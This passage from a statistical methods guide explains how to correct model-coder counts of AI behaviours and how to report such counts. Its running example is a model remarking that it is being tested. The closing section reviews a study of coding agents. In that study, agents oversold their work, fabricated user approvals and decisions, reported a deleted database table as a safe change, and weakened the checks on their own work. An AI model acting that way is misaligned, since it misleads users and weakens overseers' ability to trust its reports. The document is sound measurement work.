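F is the flagged share, T the corrected share, S the specificity and R the recall. The model coder labelled n transcripts, and people validated its labels on m₀ non-cases and m₁ cases. With 300 non-cases and 100 cases, the middle term makes up 99% of the variance. Uncertainty about recall adds little to the variance because the formula multiplies it by the square of a very small share. With a small-sample adjustment, the interval runs from 0 to 2.2%.

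If the researcher treated the 99% as exact, she would report an interval from 1.04% to 1.23%, which reflects only the large number of transcripts the model coded. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, avoids this mistake by resampling the human-labelled data along with the model outputs. Each round gives new error rates and a new corrected rate, so the spread of the results includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

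Lee and colleagues also work out how best to divide a fixed number of human labels between cases and non-cases. For this coder, their rule would assign 376 of 400 labels to non-cases and 24 to cases. A balanced sample with 200 of each is convenient for calculating an F1 score but poor for correcting the rate of a rare behaviour.

Correcting a rate with too few labels can make it less accurate. The raw 2.0% is 0.87 percentage points too high. With 300 validated non-cases, the corrected rate is a modest improvement, with a standard error of about 0.64 points. With 150, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the corrected rate would typically be off by slightly more than the raw one. Fiedler notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) that epidemiologists have known of this risk since at least 2003.

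Pinterest normally publishes its uncorrected rate internally and applies the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the invented example, the false positive rate is half the measured rate, so correction is clearly necessary. Dobi and colleagues also draw their validation samples by the same random procedure as the main sample, because the model's error rate may be higher on content that many people see. Our researcher has a similar reason to draw her non-cases from the whole collection. If she took them all from a few tasks without software tests, she would probably overestimate the specificity.

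### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, doesn't use recall or specificity. People label a random sample from the collection, and the researcher measures by how much the model coder overcounts in that sample. She then subtracts this amount from the flagged share of the whole collection:

estimate = flagged share of the collection − (flagged share of the sample − human-labelled share of the sample)

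Suppose people label 2,200 random transcripts and find 25 cases. The coder flags 44 of the same transcripts, of which 22 are cases and 22 are not. It overcounts by 19 in 2,200, or 0.86 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.01% − 0.86% = 1.15%.

A refined version, called PPI++, lets the researcher decide how much to rely on the coder:

estimate = human-labelled share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of the collection − flagged share of the sample)

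Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the coder. The researcher chooses the value that gives the smallest variance, about 0.5 in this example.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the validation sample is a random part of the same collection. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ comes as close to the true rate as any method can with those data, at least in large samples. The gains can be calculated for the invented coder:

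| What people label (2,200 transcripts in each case) | Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | Ignore the model coder | ±0.44 points |
| A random sample | Rogan-Gladen | ±0.50 points |
| A random sample | Prediction-powered inference | ±0.45 points |
| A random sample | PPI++ | ±0.33 points |
| 200 flagged and 2,000 unflagged transcripts | Weight the two samples | ±0.20 points |

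The margins are rough because some of these samples would contain very few missed cases, but they show that having a model read all 100,000 transcripts may add nothing. With the Rogan-Gladen correction or basic prediction-powered inference, the researcher would do no better than if she had used only the human labels. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a smaller variance than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

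The last row of the table shows the researcher's method for her search results, with flags in place of hits. It works best because people read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts, where most of the cases are, than of the others. With the phrase search, the same method gave a margin of about ±0.24 points, so replacing the four search phrases with this model coder would narrow the interval only slightly.

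### Reusing human labels for another model

Human labels are expensive, so a developer who has validated a model coder on one model's transcripts will want to reuse the coder's error rates for the next model. Lee and colleagues provide an argument for doing so. Recall is measured only among cases and specificity only among non-cases, so neither changes merely because cases become more or less common. If the coder's errors depend only on the true label, the Rogan-Gladen correction is valid even when the share of cases in the validation sample is very different from that in the new sample.

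Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage. If the validation sample consists of 200 cases and 200 non-cases, the invented coder misses 20 cases and wrongly flags two non-cases, so it appears to undercount by 18 in 400, or 4.5 percentage points. Without weights, prediction-powered inference would add those 4.5 points to the 2.0% and give a rate of 6.5%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 1.14%.

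*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the claim on 9,999 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The average bias of the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 percentage points as the share of positive labels in the validation sample changed. The paper's own method was off by 14 points in one direction or the other when that share was 30% or 70%. The paper acknowledges this advantage of the older correction, although it found its own method more precise in other respects.

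Fiedler objects that the coder's errors may also depend on which model wrote the text. He had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A judge model then read the reasoning in each answer, without the final choice, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true labels. Fiedler treated Qwen as the established model, estimated the judge's error rates from validation labels for Qwen's answers only, and applied those rates to both models.

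On the biology questions, Gemma was correct 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a difference of 4.8 points in Gemma's favour. Fiedler's estimates of this difference, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
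| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With shared labels, the correction made Gemma look far less accurate than Qwen when it was actually more accurate, and the intervals did not show this. The error arose because Mistral Large's recall differed between the two models. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers overall, and correcting that figure with Qwen's error rates gave an estimated accuracy of 24.4%, when the true accuracy was 76.6%.

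The algebra explains why a shared correction couldn't have helped. When both models have the same assumed specificity, it cancels out of the comparison:

corrected difference = difference in flagged shares / J

Dividing by J makes the difference larger but can't change its sign. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so a difference of −12.7 becomes about −33. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ reduces to the same formula if the two models share validation labels, so switching to PPI++ doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, using an average recall for both models also failed to correct the comparison of search results.

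Lee and colleagues and Fiedler disagree more about how safe the assumption is than about the mathematics. Lee and colleagues call it mild and realistic, since researchers use the same judge and prompt throughout. They concede in an appendix that an answer's length or style could affect the judge, and suggest estimating error rates separately for, say, short and long answers. In their test on real data, they split one set of comparisons at random into validation and test sets, so the test doesn't show what happens when the labels come from one model and the results from another. Fiedler tested that case, and the assumption failed. Reusing labels for a new batch of transcripts from the same model on similar tasks is reasonable, but a comparison between models needs human labels for outputs from both.

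Fiedler's biology example is extreme because the judges were poor, with a J of only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers. Dividing by a larger J would have exaggerated the difference less. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the judges did better. The two models were almost equally accurate there, with a true difference of 0.3 points in Gemma's favour, yet the shared correction gave −8.9 and −5.7 points, and neither interval included zero. Separate labels do not fully solve the problem either. In biology, PPI++ gave the right direction but a difference about three times too large.

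Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the gap between the two values, with intervals, before relying on shared labels. He treats a small gap as necessary but not sufficient for relying on them. In the mathematics example, the shared correction failed even though the intervals for the gap included zero.

This check is even weaker for rare behaviours. Suppose a second model has the same true rate of 1.14% as the first but writes more about software tests, so the coder's specificity on its transcripts is 98.5% instead of 99%. J falls only from 0.89 to 0.885, but the coder now flags 2.5% of the transcripts, and correcting this with the first model's error rates gives an estimate of 1.69%. The second model would appear to show the behaviour about 50% more often than the first. To detect this difference in specificity reliably, people would have to label nearly 8,000 non-cases from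 each model. Our researcher would do better to sample flagged and unflagged transcripts from each model and calculate a separate weighted estimate for each.

### When a fifth of conversations may be a tenth

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5-mini classified each user message by intent, such as asking for information, requesting a task, or expressing feelings and reflections. Each conversation was given the most common label among its user messages. Over about three years, the share of conversations labelled "Expressing" rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more in every country.

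To validate the labels, one of the researchers read 50 random conversations from each country without seeing the model's answers. After dropping ambiguous ones, they had 194. For "Expressing", the model's recall was 0.78 and its precision only 0.35. These two numbers are enough to calculate the overcount. The correctly flagged conversations equal both recall × true cases and precision × flagged conversations, so

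flagged conversations / true cases = recall / precision = 0.78 / 0.35 = 2.2

In the validation sample, the model counted about 2.2 times as many expressive conversations as the human reader did. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella disclose the low precision and call the measured share a "noisy upper bound", but they report the uncorrected figure of one fifth in their abstract and conclusion.

Dividing a fifth by 2.2 gives about 9%. This would be a fair estimate if precision were the same in the latest conversations as in the validation sample, but precision depends on how common the category is. The invented coder's precision would rise from 51% to 91% in a collection where 10% of transcripts are cases. If expressive conversations did become more common, precision probably rose too, so dividing every month's figure by 2.2 would correct the recent months too much and the early ones too little.

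The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for a changing mix of conversations, but it assumes that the model's error rates stay constant, which looks doubtful here. Suppose the model labelled a fifth of the validation sample as expressive. Since 65% of those labels were wrong, false positives would make up 13% of the sample, and the model would have mislabelled about 14% of the conversations that weren't expressive. At that error rate, it should have labelled at least 14% of the conversations in the early months as expressive too. It labelled only a few per cent that way, so its error rate must have changed, perhaps because users began to write to ChatGPT more personally while still asking for something.

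That would also affect the study's evidence that individual users became more expressive. Between users' first three active months and their last three, the share of "Expressing" rose by 13.7 percentage points (interval 12.0 to 15.3). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained the interval by resampling users, so it doesn't include labelling errors. Some of the rise could be additional false positives.

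Many of these may be errors only under a particular definition. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella explain that when a conversation combined a personal disclosure with a request, the model often chose "Expressing" where the human reader had chosen asking or doing. A researcher studying how often people confide in ChatGPT might want to count these conversations as expressive. The correction estimates only how many conversations the human reader would have called expressive, so it is no better than that reader's definition.

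A separate validation sample for each period and country would show whether the error rates changed, but 50 conversations per sample would not be enough. If 9% are expressive, a sample of 50 contains four or five expressive conversations, and missing one more would lower the estimated recall by at least 20 percentage points.

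## What to publish so that others can check the count

Readers can work out that ChatGPT users may confide in it less often than the headline share suggests, but only because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella published the recall and precision of their labels. Our researcher's readers need similar numbers to test her 1.14% or recalculate it under a different rule.

### The record

The table lists what she should publish, in the order she does the work. A paper needs every item, but a short post needs only those marked "post", most of which fit in a single clause.

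| Stage | Item | Error that readers could not detect without it | Needed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source, dates, model version, system prompt and settings | The rate comes from unusual tasks or settings | Post, paper |
| Collection | Number of transcripts removed for each reason | Cleaning removed many of the cases | Post, paper |
| Unit | The unit, the denominator, and the number of tasks and attempts | The rate is high only because transcripts are long or attempts are many | Post, paper |
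| Sample | How she drew it, and the size of each group | She picked interesting transcripts or forgot the weights | Post, paper |
| Sample | Random seed and order of the list | She redrew the sample until it suited her | Paper |
| Search | Exact terms, text searched and matching rules | The search matched words the model had only read | Post, paper |
| Search | Terms tried and dropped, pilot set, date of freezing | She adjusted the terms until the rate looked right | Paper |
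| Search | Non-hits read and cases found among them, for each model | The search missed many cases, or missed more for one model | Post, paper |
| Codebook | Definition, one example and one near miss | The headline names a different behaviour from the one she counted | Post, paper |
| Codebook | Full text of every version, with dates | The definition changed during coding | Paper |
| Ambiguous matches | Clear cases, clear non-cases, ambiguous matches, and how she counted the last | A default rule decided the result | Post, paper |
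| Coders | Who they were, their training and what they knew | Expectations influenced the labels | Paper |
| Coders | Cross-table of two coders' labels for each category, from before any discussion | Another careful reader would reach a different count | Paper |
| Model coder, if any | Exact version and prompt | The labels follow a rule that the definition doesn't mention | Post, paper |
| Model coder, if any | Settings, failures and repeat runs | The coder failed mostly on genuine cases | Paper |
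| Model coder, if any | Human labels for random samples of its positives and negatives | Most of its positives are wrong | Post, paper |
| Calculation | Formula, interval and the errors the interval covers | The interval leaves out the largest error | Post, paper |
| Calculation | Label table with one row per transcript, and the code | The arithmetic is wrong, or a few tasks supply most of the cases | Paper |
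| Evidence | A few examples in a post; in a paper, every case and every rejected doubtful match | All the coders misread the same kind of remark | Post, paper |
| Interests | Ties between the researchers and the model's developer | The doubtful choices all favour whoever paid for the study | Post, paper |

Reading non-hits takes more work than anything else on the short list. A researcher who has read none can still publish, but she should say so, remove the false hits from her count, and present the result as a minimum.

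### The flow of counts

A flow of counts gives the number of transcripts at each stage, from the saved files to the final cases. Suppose the developer's server held 110,640 files, including the pilot transcripts and some that a script had saved twice.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the server | | 110,640 |
| Remove duplicates | 640 | 110,000 |
| Set aside the pilot transcripts (500 tasks) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
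| Remove unfinished runs | 0 (6,000 reached the token limit but stay in) | 100,000 |

The search then splits the collection in two:

| | Hits | Non-hits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 1,200 | 98,800 | 100,000 |
| Not read for the count | 1,000 | 96,800 | 97,800 |
| Read | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Clear non-cases | 46 | 1,994 | 2,040 |
| Ambiguous, rejected | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Ambiguous, accepted | 16 | 0 | 16 |
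| Clear cases | 124 | 6 | 130 |
| All cases found | 140 | 6 | 146 |
| Transcripts that each one read stands for | 6 | 49.4 | |
| Estimated cases | 840 | 296 | 1,136 |

Every column has to add up, so a reader can quickly spot a missing group. Nobody outside the team could reconcile the sample sizes for the refusal coder in Dubois and colleagues' guide, and a table like this would have resolved the problem.

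### A model methods paragraph

In a paper, the researcher could describe her count like this:

> We searched 100,000 transcripts in which one model (full version name) attempted 5,000 tasks 20 times each in August 2026. We had removed duplicates but kept unfinished runs. We searched the model's replies and recorded reasoning for four phrases chosen in advance using other tasks: "being tested", "this is a test", "testing me" and "test scenario". The search returned 1,200 transcripts. We read random samples of 200 hits and 2,000 non-hits, and counted a transcript as a case if the model wrote, in its own voice, that somebody was or might be testing it (codebook 1.0). Among the hits, 124 were clear cases, 46 were clear non-cases and 30 were ambiguous; two adjudicators accepted 16 of the 30 as cases. Among the non-hits, six were cases. Weighting the samples by group size gives an estimate of 1.14%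 of transcripts (95% interval 0.93% to 1.49%, sampling error only). Counting none of the ambiguous hits gives 1.04%, and counting all of them gives 1.22%. Two outside coders applied codebook 1.1, which adds the adjudicators' rulings, to 200 further hits and agreed on 192 (kappa 0.90). The interval does not cover other tasks. The developer funded this work. The search script, codebooks, labels and code are at (address).

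The paragraph gives both codebook versions because the kappa of 0.90 was measured with version 1.1, while the count used version 1.0. Two outsiders using version 1.0 might have agreed less often.

A post could shorten this to three sentences and a link: "In about 1.1% of 100,000 transcripts (0.9% to 1.5%), the model wrote that somebody was or might be testing it. We searched for four phrases, then read 200 of the 1,200 hits and 2,000 of the other transcripts. We counted 16 of the 30 doubtful hits." The linked page would contain the rest of the short list.

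### How much papers leave out

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often have people label text to build or test a language model. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited how well papers describe this work. They covered papers from 2018 to 2025 in the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "manual annotation" and "crowdworker", and found 1,995 candidate papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then read each paper in full and recorded the information in it about the labelling. They counted annotation tasks rather than papers, because one paper can contain several. In each task, people label the same data under the same instructions. The final set has 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers.

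According to the audit's appendix, 2,030 tasks (76%) had no description of how the researchers settled disagreements, and 1,605 (60%) had no named measure of agreement and therefore no agreement value. Both counts include tasks with a single annotator, where disagreement is impossible, so the share of real omissions must be lower. Papers reported how many items people had labelled for 86.0% of tasks, but released their guidelines for only 34.1% and described any training for only 18.7%. They gave less detail when people judged a model's outputs than when people built a dataset.

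The appendix lists agreement measures as missing in 55.7% of the category's entries for 2018–2021 and 48.3% for 2022–2025. A task with two measures has two entries, so the shares of tasks with no measure are higher, at 66% and 58%. Readers can make this correction because the appendix prints the counts next to the percentages.

The audit's own coding is only moderately reliable. At least two people coded each of 41 papers, containing 72 tasks, and then settled their differences. Averaged over all categories, Gemini matched the settled labels with an alpha of 0.606, compared with 0.585 between the human coders. Gemini's alpha was 0.735 for the agreement measure but only 0.539 for adjudication, so the 76% for adjudication is less certain than the 60% for the agreement measure. The test was probably easier than the actual coding, because the team started with 61 papers and dropped those where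 they couldn't agree on the number of tasks or found more than three difficult tasks. The published comparison covers 64 of the 72 tasks.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also checked whether searching by keyword had distorted the results. They drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years, of which 1,085 (36%) contained human annotation, and compared how often each coded value occurred in the two sets. The statistically significant differences averaged 5.2 percentage points and ranged from 16 points lower to 18 points higher in the keyword set. The differences had no consistent direction, which is useful evidence that the keyword papers aren't simply better or worse reported than the rest.

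The check doesn't measure the keywords' recall, although the audit describes its collection as "high-recall". If 36% of all papers at these venues contain annotation, as in the random sample, and the 1,995 candidates were all the papers that matched, then recall would be 90% if the venues had published only about 4,900 papers in eight years, and about 44% if they had published 10,000. The team could have measured recall directly by running the 34 terms on the 1,085 papers in the random sample that contained annotation.

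Outsiders can examine the audit this closely because its appendices contain the search terms, the codebook and the full prompt. The prompt also explains why Gemini answered "no" to the question about screening crowdworkers for 1,736 tasks, although only 834 tasks relied on crowdworkers. Its instructions for tasks without crowdworkers were to answer "NA" in one place and "no" in another. At least about half of the "no" answers were therefore for tasks that had no crowdworkers to screen.

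Checklists may do little to close such gaps. In 2022 the ACL introduced one that asks authors to reflect on their data and annotation. Reporting had been improving since 2018, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate gain. Improvement was slower afterwards. They caution that they can't tell from their data what the checklist caused, and good practice may already have been spreading when it was introduced.

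### What two sets of guidelines ask for

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced the GUIDE-LLM checklist in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). A panel of experts rated candidate items in two rounds, with 68 members in the first and 80 in the second. Items stayed if more than two thirds voted for them, which left 14. Several rejected items, including the release of conversation transcripts, were kept as optional. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that some panel members also wrote the paper and that the vote may have removed items that matter in particular contexts.

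*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025; last revised June 2026) sets out eight guidelines. They separate requirements ("must"), which are mostly about disclosure, from recommendations ("should"), which are mostly about method.

| | *GUIDE-LLM* | Baltes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model coder | Exact version, date of access, settings | Required: exact version, date, settings the researchers chose |
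| Prompt | Exact text and any refinements | Required: all prompts, including coding guides; recommended: how they developed |
| Human check | How researchers selected the outputs, how they settled disagreements, agreement statistics | Validation against human judgement |
| Unusable answers | How researchers handled them and whether they excluded any data | Required: the role of any processing after the model answers |
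| Search terms | No item | Not in the guidelines on models, prompts and logs |
| Ambiguous matches | No item | Not in the guidelines on models, prompts and logs |

Both would improve a study that uses a model coder. *GUIDE-LLM* asks whether reviewers read a random sample or deliberately included extra rare cases. But our researcher could complete its checklist for her phrase search without mentioning the four phrases or the 30 ambiguous hits. She would name the model she studied and its settings, then write "N/A" for every item about a language model used as a tool. The question about disagreements comes closest to covering ambiguous hits, but two coders can agree that a remark is doubtful, and readers still wouldn't know how they counted it.

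These are gaps for frequency claims in particular, since both documents cover everything from simulated survey participants to coding assistants. A researcher can use either one to report on the model coder and take the items on searching and ambiguity from the longer table above. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), on language models in political and social science, recommends that researchers summarise the other models, prompts and settings they tried in any significant way. For searching, a list of dropped search terms would serve the same purpose.

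### When the outputs are private

A developer may be unable to release the transcripts because they contain users' conversations, a client's code, or tasks that would be useless for future tests once public. Baltes and colleagues say that researchers must fully disclose their instruments even when they can't disclose the object they studied. The instruments here include the search terms, the codebook and the coder's prompt, so a contract that covers the transcripts is no reason to withhold these materials.

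What others can check depends on what the developer releases instead:

| Release | What others can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted examples | Whether the quoted remarks fit the definition | The rate, and whether the examples are typical |
| Synthetic near-equivalents | Whether the search and the coder treat such texts as the report claims | How both perform on real transcripts |
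| Label table without text | Totals, weights, intervals, agreement between coders, clustering by task | Whether any label is correct |
| Code and codebook | The rules, and what they produce on other transcripts | The result for these transcripts |
| Access for an outside auditor | Labels, missed cases and exclusions | The auditor, and the completeness of what the auditor saw |

Redaction works best when the researcher shows where she made changes. Baltes and colleagues require authors to anonymise personal identifiers, replace proprietary code with placeholders and highlight the modified sections. But redaction can remove the words a reader needs to settle a doubtful case. If our researcher blacks out a client's file, a reader can't tell whether "this is a test" was the model's own remark or a line it copied from that file.

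Synthetic near-equivalents are invented transcripts that resemble the private ones. They work well for showing borderline cases, such as a model that quotes a note about a test and then accepts it. They can't supply error rates, because whoever writes them will tend to use the phrasings she already knows. The researcher could also run her search and codebook on real transcripts from a public collection, such as METR's labelled transcripts, and publish those results with the text.

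A label table takes little space and lets readers check the count. Hers would have one row for each transcript she read, listing a random number for the transcript, another for its task, the phrase it matched, each coder's label, the codebook version and the final decision. Readers could use it to recalculate the 1.14%, test other rules for the ambiguous hits and see whether the cases came from only a few tasks. They could not tell from the table if both coders had wrongly counted remarks about test servers.

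Only somebody who can read the transcripts can find that kind of error. An auditor should draw her own large random sample from the whole collection, not only from the hits. Suppose she rereads a random 300 of the 1,994 non-hits that our researcher labelled as non-cases, and finds no mistakes. The researcher could still have overlooked about 18 cases among the 1,994. Each would represent 49.4 transcripts, so the true rate could be about 2.0% instead of 1.14%. The auditor should therefore publish how many transcripts of each kind she read, along with her verdict.

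Where an audit is impossible, the developer can still release the label table, the instruments and some redacted examples. Readers could then check the method and the arithmetic, but would have to take the labels on trust. Baltes and colleagues accept studies of things others can't inspect as valid contributions, but say the contribution is weaker the less others can inspect.

### Cost and evasion

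Most of the record takes little extra work to publish, because the researcher already needed the search terms to run the search and the counts to calculate the rate. Redacting the transcripts takes much longer. At ten minutes each, all 2,200 would take more than 360 hours, while the 146 cases and 14 rejected doubtful hits would take about 27. It makes sense to start with those 160, since they include every transcript that a different rule for doubtful hits could have added to the count or removed from it.

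A public package can also fail to run or to reproduce the original results. Baltes and colleagues cite a study by Angermeir and others of 85 software-engineering papers about language models. Eighteen used OpenAI's models and provided their materials, but only five of those packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Before publishing, our researcher should ask a colleague to recalculate the 1.14% using only the package. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends putting everything in a public repository at once instead of releasing it piece by piece.

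Publishing search terms can make them less effective in future searches. If a company uses the same list to detect abuse on its service, users who read it can choose other words. A developer could also train its next model to avoid the four published phrases, which would reduce the number of hits even if the model wrote that it might be in a test as often as before. Publication doesn't change transcripts that already exist, and the risk is small for phrases as easy to guess as "being tested".

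Withholding the list of phrases matters less to readers if somebody also read the non-hits. Our researcher sampled hits and non-hits at random and weighted them, so her estimate doesn't rely on having chosen good phrases. A poor list would have moved cases from the hits to the non-hits and widened the interval, but it wouldn't have biased the total. Readers who trusted the labels could therefore accept her 1.14% without seeing the phrases. The developer's original 1.2% was only a count of hits, so readers would need the phrases to know what was counted.

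A developer that is still using a list of search terms for monitoring can publish the results for hits and non-hits, show the terms to an auditor, and release the list once it is no longer in use. A better option is to write a separate list for the published count and leave the monitoring list out of the study.

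## Checking three published claims

The items in the disclosure table can also be asked as questions about other people's published counts. What did the researchers count, and out of what total? How did they find the cases, who coded them, and how did they handle the doubtful ones? Which errors did they measure, and what could an outsider recompute? The answers in this section concern only the reporting, because how well a claim is reported doesn't determine whether it is true.

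### Suicidal planning among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

The two rates differ in definition as well as in unit. A message that hints at suicidal thoughts without any plan or intent could count towards the second figure and not the first. Readers therefore can't combine the two rates to work out how many such messages an affected user sends. OpenAI gives no total for users or messages, and it doesn't say whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's replies. The share of users would probably be higher over a month than over a week, because each user would have had longer to show a sign.

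The post says little about how OpenAI found the cases. A footnote mentions conversations "flagged by our system", and the main text describes taxonomies, which are detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like. OpenAI says it reviews its definitions with outside experts. The post doesn't describe the system or its instructions, say whether the system covered all conversations or a sample, or explain how OpenAI counted doubtful ones.

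OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's *response* was desirable. That figure is not a check on these labels, because it doesn't measure whether clinicians would agree on which users showed signs of planning suicide. OpenAI's post includes no figure for that.

OpenAI warns in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it doesn't report how many of its own flags were wrong, or whether it had corrected the 0.15% for false positives.

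Suppose it had not, and that its system finds 80% of the users who show signs. Out of a million users, the system flags 1,500. With invented false positive rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives very different true rates:

| False positive rate | False flags among the 1,500 | True share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.19% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 0.13% |
| 0.10% | 1,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 0% |

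If the 0.15% is a raw share, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.15%, because there can't be more false flags than flags. The system would then be right about at least 99.8% of the users without signs. This would be true whatever share of the flags were wrong, from none to all.

Counting users instead of messages can also multiply the errors. Suppose the system checks one message at a time and wrongly flags one innocent message in 100,000. This would add only 0.001 percentage points to the 0.05% of messages. But if every user sends 100 messages a week and a single flag is enough to count a user, it would wrongly count about 0.1% of users, two thirds of the published 0.15%.

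OpenAI calls its figures current best estimates that "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. It adds that small differences in measurement can significantly affect such low rates, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. These warnings are right, but without an interval or an error rate, readers can't tell whether a material change would be a tenth of the figure or most of it.

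Nobody outside OpenAI can recompute either rate, and there are good reasons not to release conversations about suicide. OpenAI could still have clinicians read the conversations of 200 randomly chosen flagged users and publish what share the clinicians confirm. If they confirmed 70, precision would be 35%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 42%. The system would then have correctly flagged about 0.05% of users, and the true rate, as judged by those clinicians, would be at least that high.

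### Overselling by coding agents

In August 2026, Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The paper covers about 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest came from the work of Transluce's own staff.

One of the two behaviours Transluce counted is "overselling success". An agent oversells if it would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supports. This counts as overselling even if the agent didn't mean to mislead or the claim was later corrected.

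Transluce publishes the rubric for this category. It requires the model coder to list the agent's claims, look for the evidence behind each one, and screen out honest reports, labelled estimates and gaps that the agent admitted. In the most severe worked example, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers, and the agent made up the user's decisions and saved them as a record. In a borderline example, the agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page. In the negative example, the agent correctly reported that 256 tests had passed.

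The coder, Claude Opus 5, decides whether overselling is present, whether that was a "tough call", and whether the case is severe. A case is severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if it vouched for unreviewed code that had gone live. Transluce reports separate rates for the two collections. The last column here pools them:

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions | Both, pooled |
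|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged | 4,788 | 3,627 | 8,415 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% | about 22% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% | about 1.1% |

The post's conclusion applies the 1.8% rate to all 8,600 transcripts, but that rate is for SWE-chat alone. The rate across all the transcripts would be about 1.1%.

The conclusion also describes the 1.8% as cases in which the agent fabricated a human approval or claimed that an unfinished review had passed. The rubric's severe category is broader and includes, for example, an agent that deletes a database table and reports a safe change.

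The rules for doubtful cases are clear. When the arguments for and against are about equally strong, the coder marks the case as a tough call but still has to answer yes or no. The menu link, for instance, counts as overselling. Transluce doesn't report the number of tough calls, so readers can't tell how far the 34.7% would fall if all of them counted as "no". Under the rubric for severity, anything the transcript leaves unknown counts as not severe, so the 1.8% is a cautious figure as far as doubtful cases are concerned.

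Some sessions are also missing from the denominator. Transluce judged 4,990 SWE-chat sessions for its other category, monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its own work without permission. It judged 202 fewer for overselling and doesn't say why. If both counts started from the same sessions, the overall rate with the missing sessions included could be anywhere from 33% to 37%, and the severe rate anywhere from 1.7% to 5.8%. A severe rate of 5.8% is very unlikely, since all 202 would have to be severe cases. But the missing sessions could well contain more overselling than the rest if the coder failed mainly on long sessions, in which an agent makes more claims.

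Most of the human checking took place while Transluce was developing the rubric. Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, drafted the rubric, and the researchers rewrote it where necessary. They tried it on 100 random sessions, spot-checked those marked as severe, and compared the results with "a small hand-labeled set". They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again.

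This is a sensible way to reduce false positives among the severe cases, which was Transluce's main aim, but it doesn't measure how many remain. Transluce doesn't report the size of the hand-labelled set or the final rubric's precision or recall. The 1.8% corresponds to about 86 sessions. If the coder wrongly marked 1% of the sessions that weren't severe as severe, about 47 of those 86 would be false positives. The non-severe cases make up nearly all of the 34.7%, and they were checked less than the severe ones.

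Two other features of the SWE-chat sessions could affect the rates. Six Anthropic models produced about 96% of the sessions judged for overselling, and the coder is also an Anthropic model, but Transluce doesn't report a test for favouritism. The sessions are also clustered by user. Transluce discloses that one person's sessions accounted for 41 of roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, but it gives no such breakdown for overselling and doesn't say whether its confidence intervals allow for clustering.

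Transluce warns readers not to compare models, because each one worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. The warning is necessary because Transluce's chart shows overselling rates of 62.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% for Opus 4.7, based on only 37 and 46 sessions.

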